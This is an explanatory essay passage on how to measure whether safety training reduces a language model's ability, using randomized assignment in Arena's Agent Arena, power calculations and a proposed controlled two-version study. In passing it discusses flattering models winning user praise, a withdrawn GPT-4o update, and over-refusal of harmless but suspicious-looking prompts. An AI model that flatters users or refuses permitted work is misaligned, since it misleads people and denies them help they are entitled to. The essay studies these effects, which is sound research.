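A vote records a first impression, but some losses appear only when someone tries to use the answer. Researchers can look for these losses by randomly assigning people to different versions of the model and comparing how their work turns out. Because random assignment gives each version similar users with similar tasks, any difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from the versions.

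Arena already does much of this in Agent Arena, which it launched in June 2026. Its software picks the model for each session at random, and the user works with that model alone. The effect of a model is

effect = average outcome with that model − average outcome with the baseline mix of models

The calculation corrects for some models appearing more often than others, and gives recent sessions more weight. The original ranking averaged five outcomes. Three came from users: whether they marked the task a success, whether they praised more than they complained, and whether they accepted the model's response to a correction. The other two were how quickly the model recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. (Arena revised these measures in November.)

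A developer could enter two versions of a model and compare their effects directly. Data would arrive quickly, because users gave the site's agents 160,480 tasks in one week. The results would cover things that an ordinary battle never tests, such as whether a program still runs after an hour of changes.

But outcomes that depend on the user's approval have the same faults as votes. Someone who gets working malware will mark the task a success. A model that rightly rejects a mistaken correction will look hard to steer, and one that flatters will be praised. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update were also comparisons with real users, and they favoured the version that the company soon withdrew. The prompts still need sorting, and someone other than the user has to check at least some of the work.

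Random assignment by session also ends too early to show whether refusals drive people away. To measure that, a company would have to keep each person on one version for weeks and count how many return. It would need nearly 10,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 48% in the share who come back after a month.

### A study of two versions

A large developer could afford to combine these remedies in one study. It would start with copies of a model that has already learned to be helpful. Some would receive safety training, and the others, as controls, would receive the same amount of training on ordinary requests. Since repeated runs of one method can give opposite results, the developer should train at least three copies of each kind and spread the battles among them.

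Four thousand people, a quarter of them professionals with questions from their own fields, would submit real tasks. Three people would label each prompt before either copy answered it. A day later, the participants would return to vote on pairs of anonymous answers to their own legitimate prompts. The delay would also keep harmful requests away from the less careful copy, which would be unsafe to put on a public site. Researchers would run the harmful prompts offline and would not need votes on them.

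The number of battles depends on the smallest loss worth detecting:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 × (1 − t) / d²

Here t is the share of ties and d is the loss in win rate. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. A loss of 10 Arena points lowers the win rate by 1.44 percentage points. If 30% of battles are ties, the study needs about 6,600 battles to detect that loss. Showing that any difference is smaller than 10 points takes more battles. If there is no true difference, about 8,900 battles give an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval falls within 10 points of zero.

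| Prompts | Number | What to measure | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, legitimate | 9,000 | Votes | 6 points |
| Professional, legitimate | 3,000 | Votes, and accuracy as checked by another expert | 10 points for votes |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 1,000 | Share refused | 1.4 percentage points, if 5% refused |
| Harmful | 500 | Share fulfilled | 3 percentage points, if 15% fulfilled |

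The margins of error on the votes would be slightly wider in practice, because each person votes three times and refusals reduce the number of battles in which both copies answer. Still, the total number of battles needed is modest because the copies are compared directly with each other. Comparing each copy with other models of similar strength instead would take four times as many battles for the same precision.

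The experts who check accuracy should not know which copy wrote an answer or how anyone voted. If one copy is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the 3,000 professional prompts, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy would be about 1.6 percentage points.

The developer should publish in advance how it will interpret the results for legitimate prompts that both copies answered:

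| Careful copy's votes | Its accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Safety training reduced ability, and voters noticed |
| Lower | Unchanged | Voters dislike its manner, or it lost a quality that the accuracy check missed |
| Unchanged | Lower | Safety training reduced ability, and voters missed it |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Little sign of lost ability; a lower public score would come mainly from refusals |

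If the careful copy got fewer votes and was also less accurate, that would support reading a drop in win rate as a loss of ability, but only if the two drops matched in size. Suppose its win rate fell 40 points on the full mix of prompts and 12 on the legitimate ones that both copies answered. The copy would have lost some ability, but the win rate on the full mix would overstate the loss more than threefold. If its votes held steady while experts found more mistakes, the votes would understate the loss, and a developer who trusted them would release a worse model believing that safety training had not harmed it.
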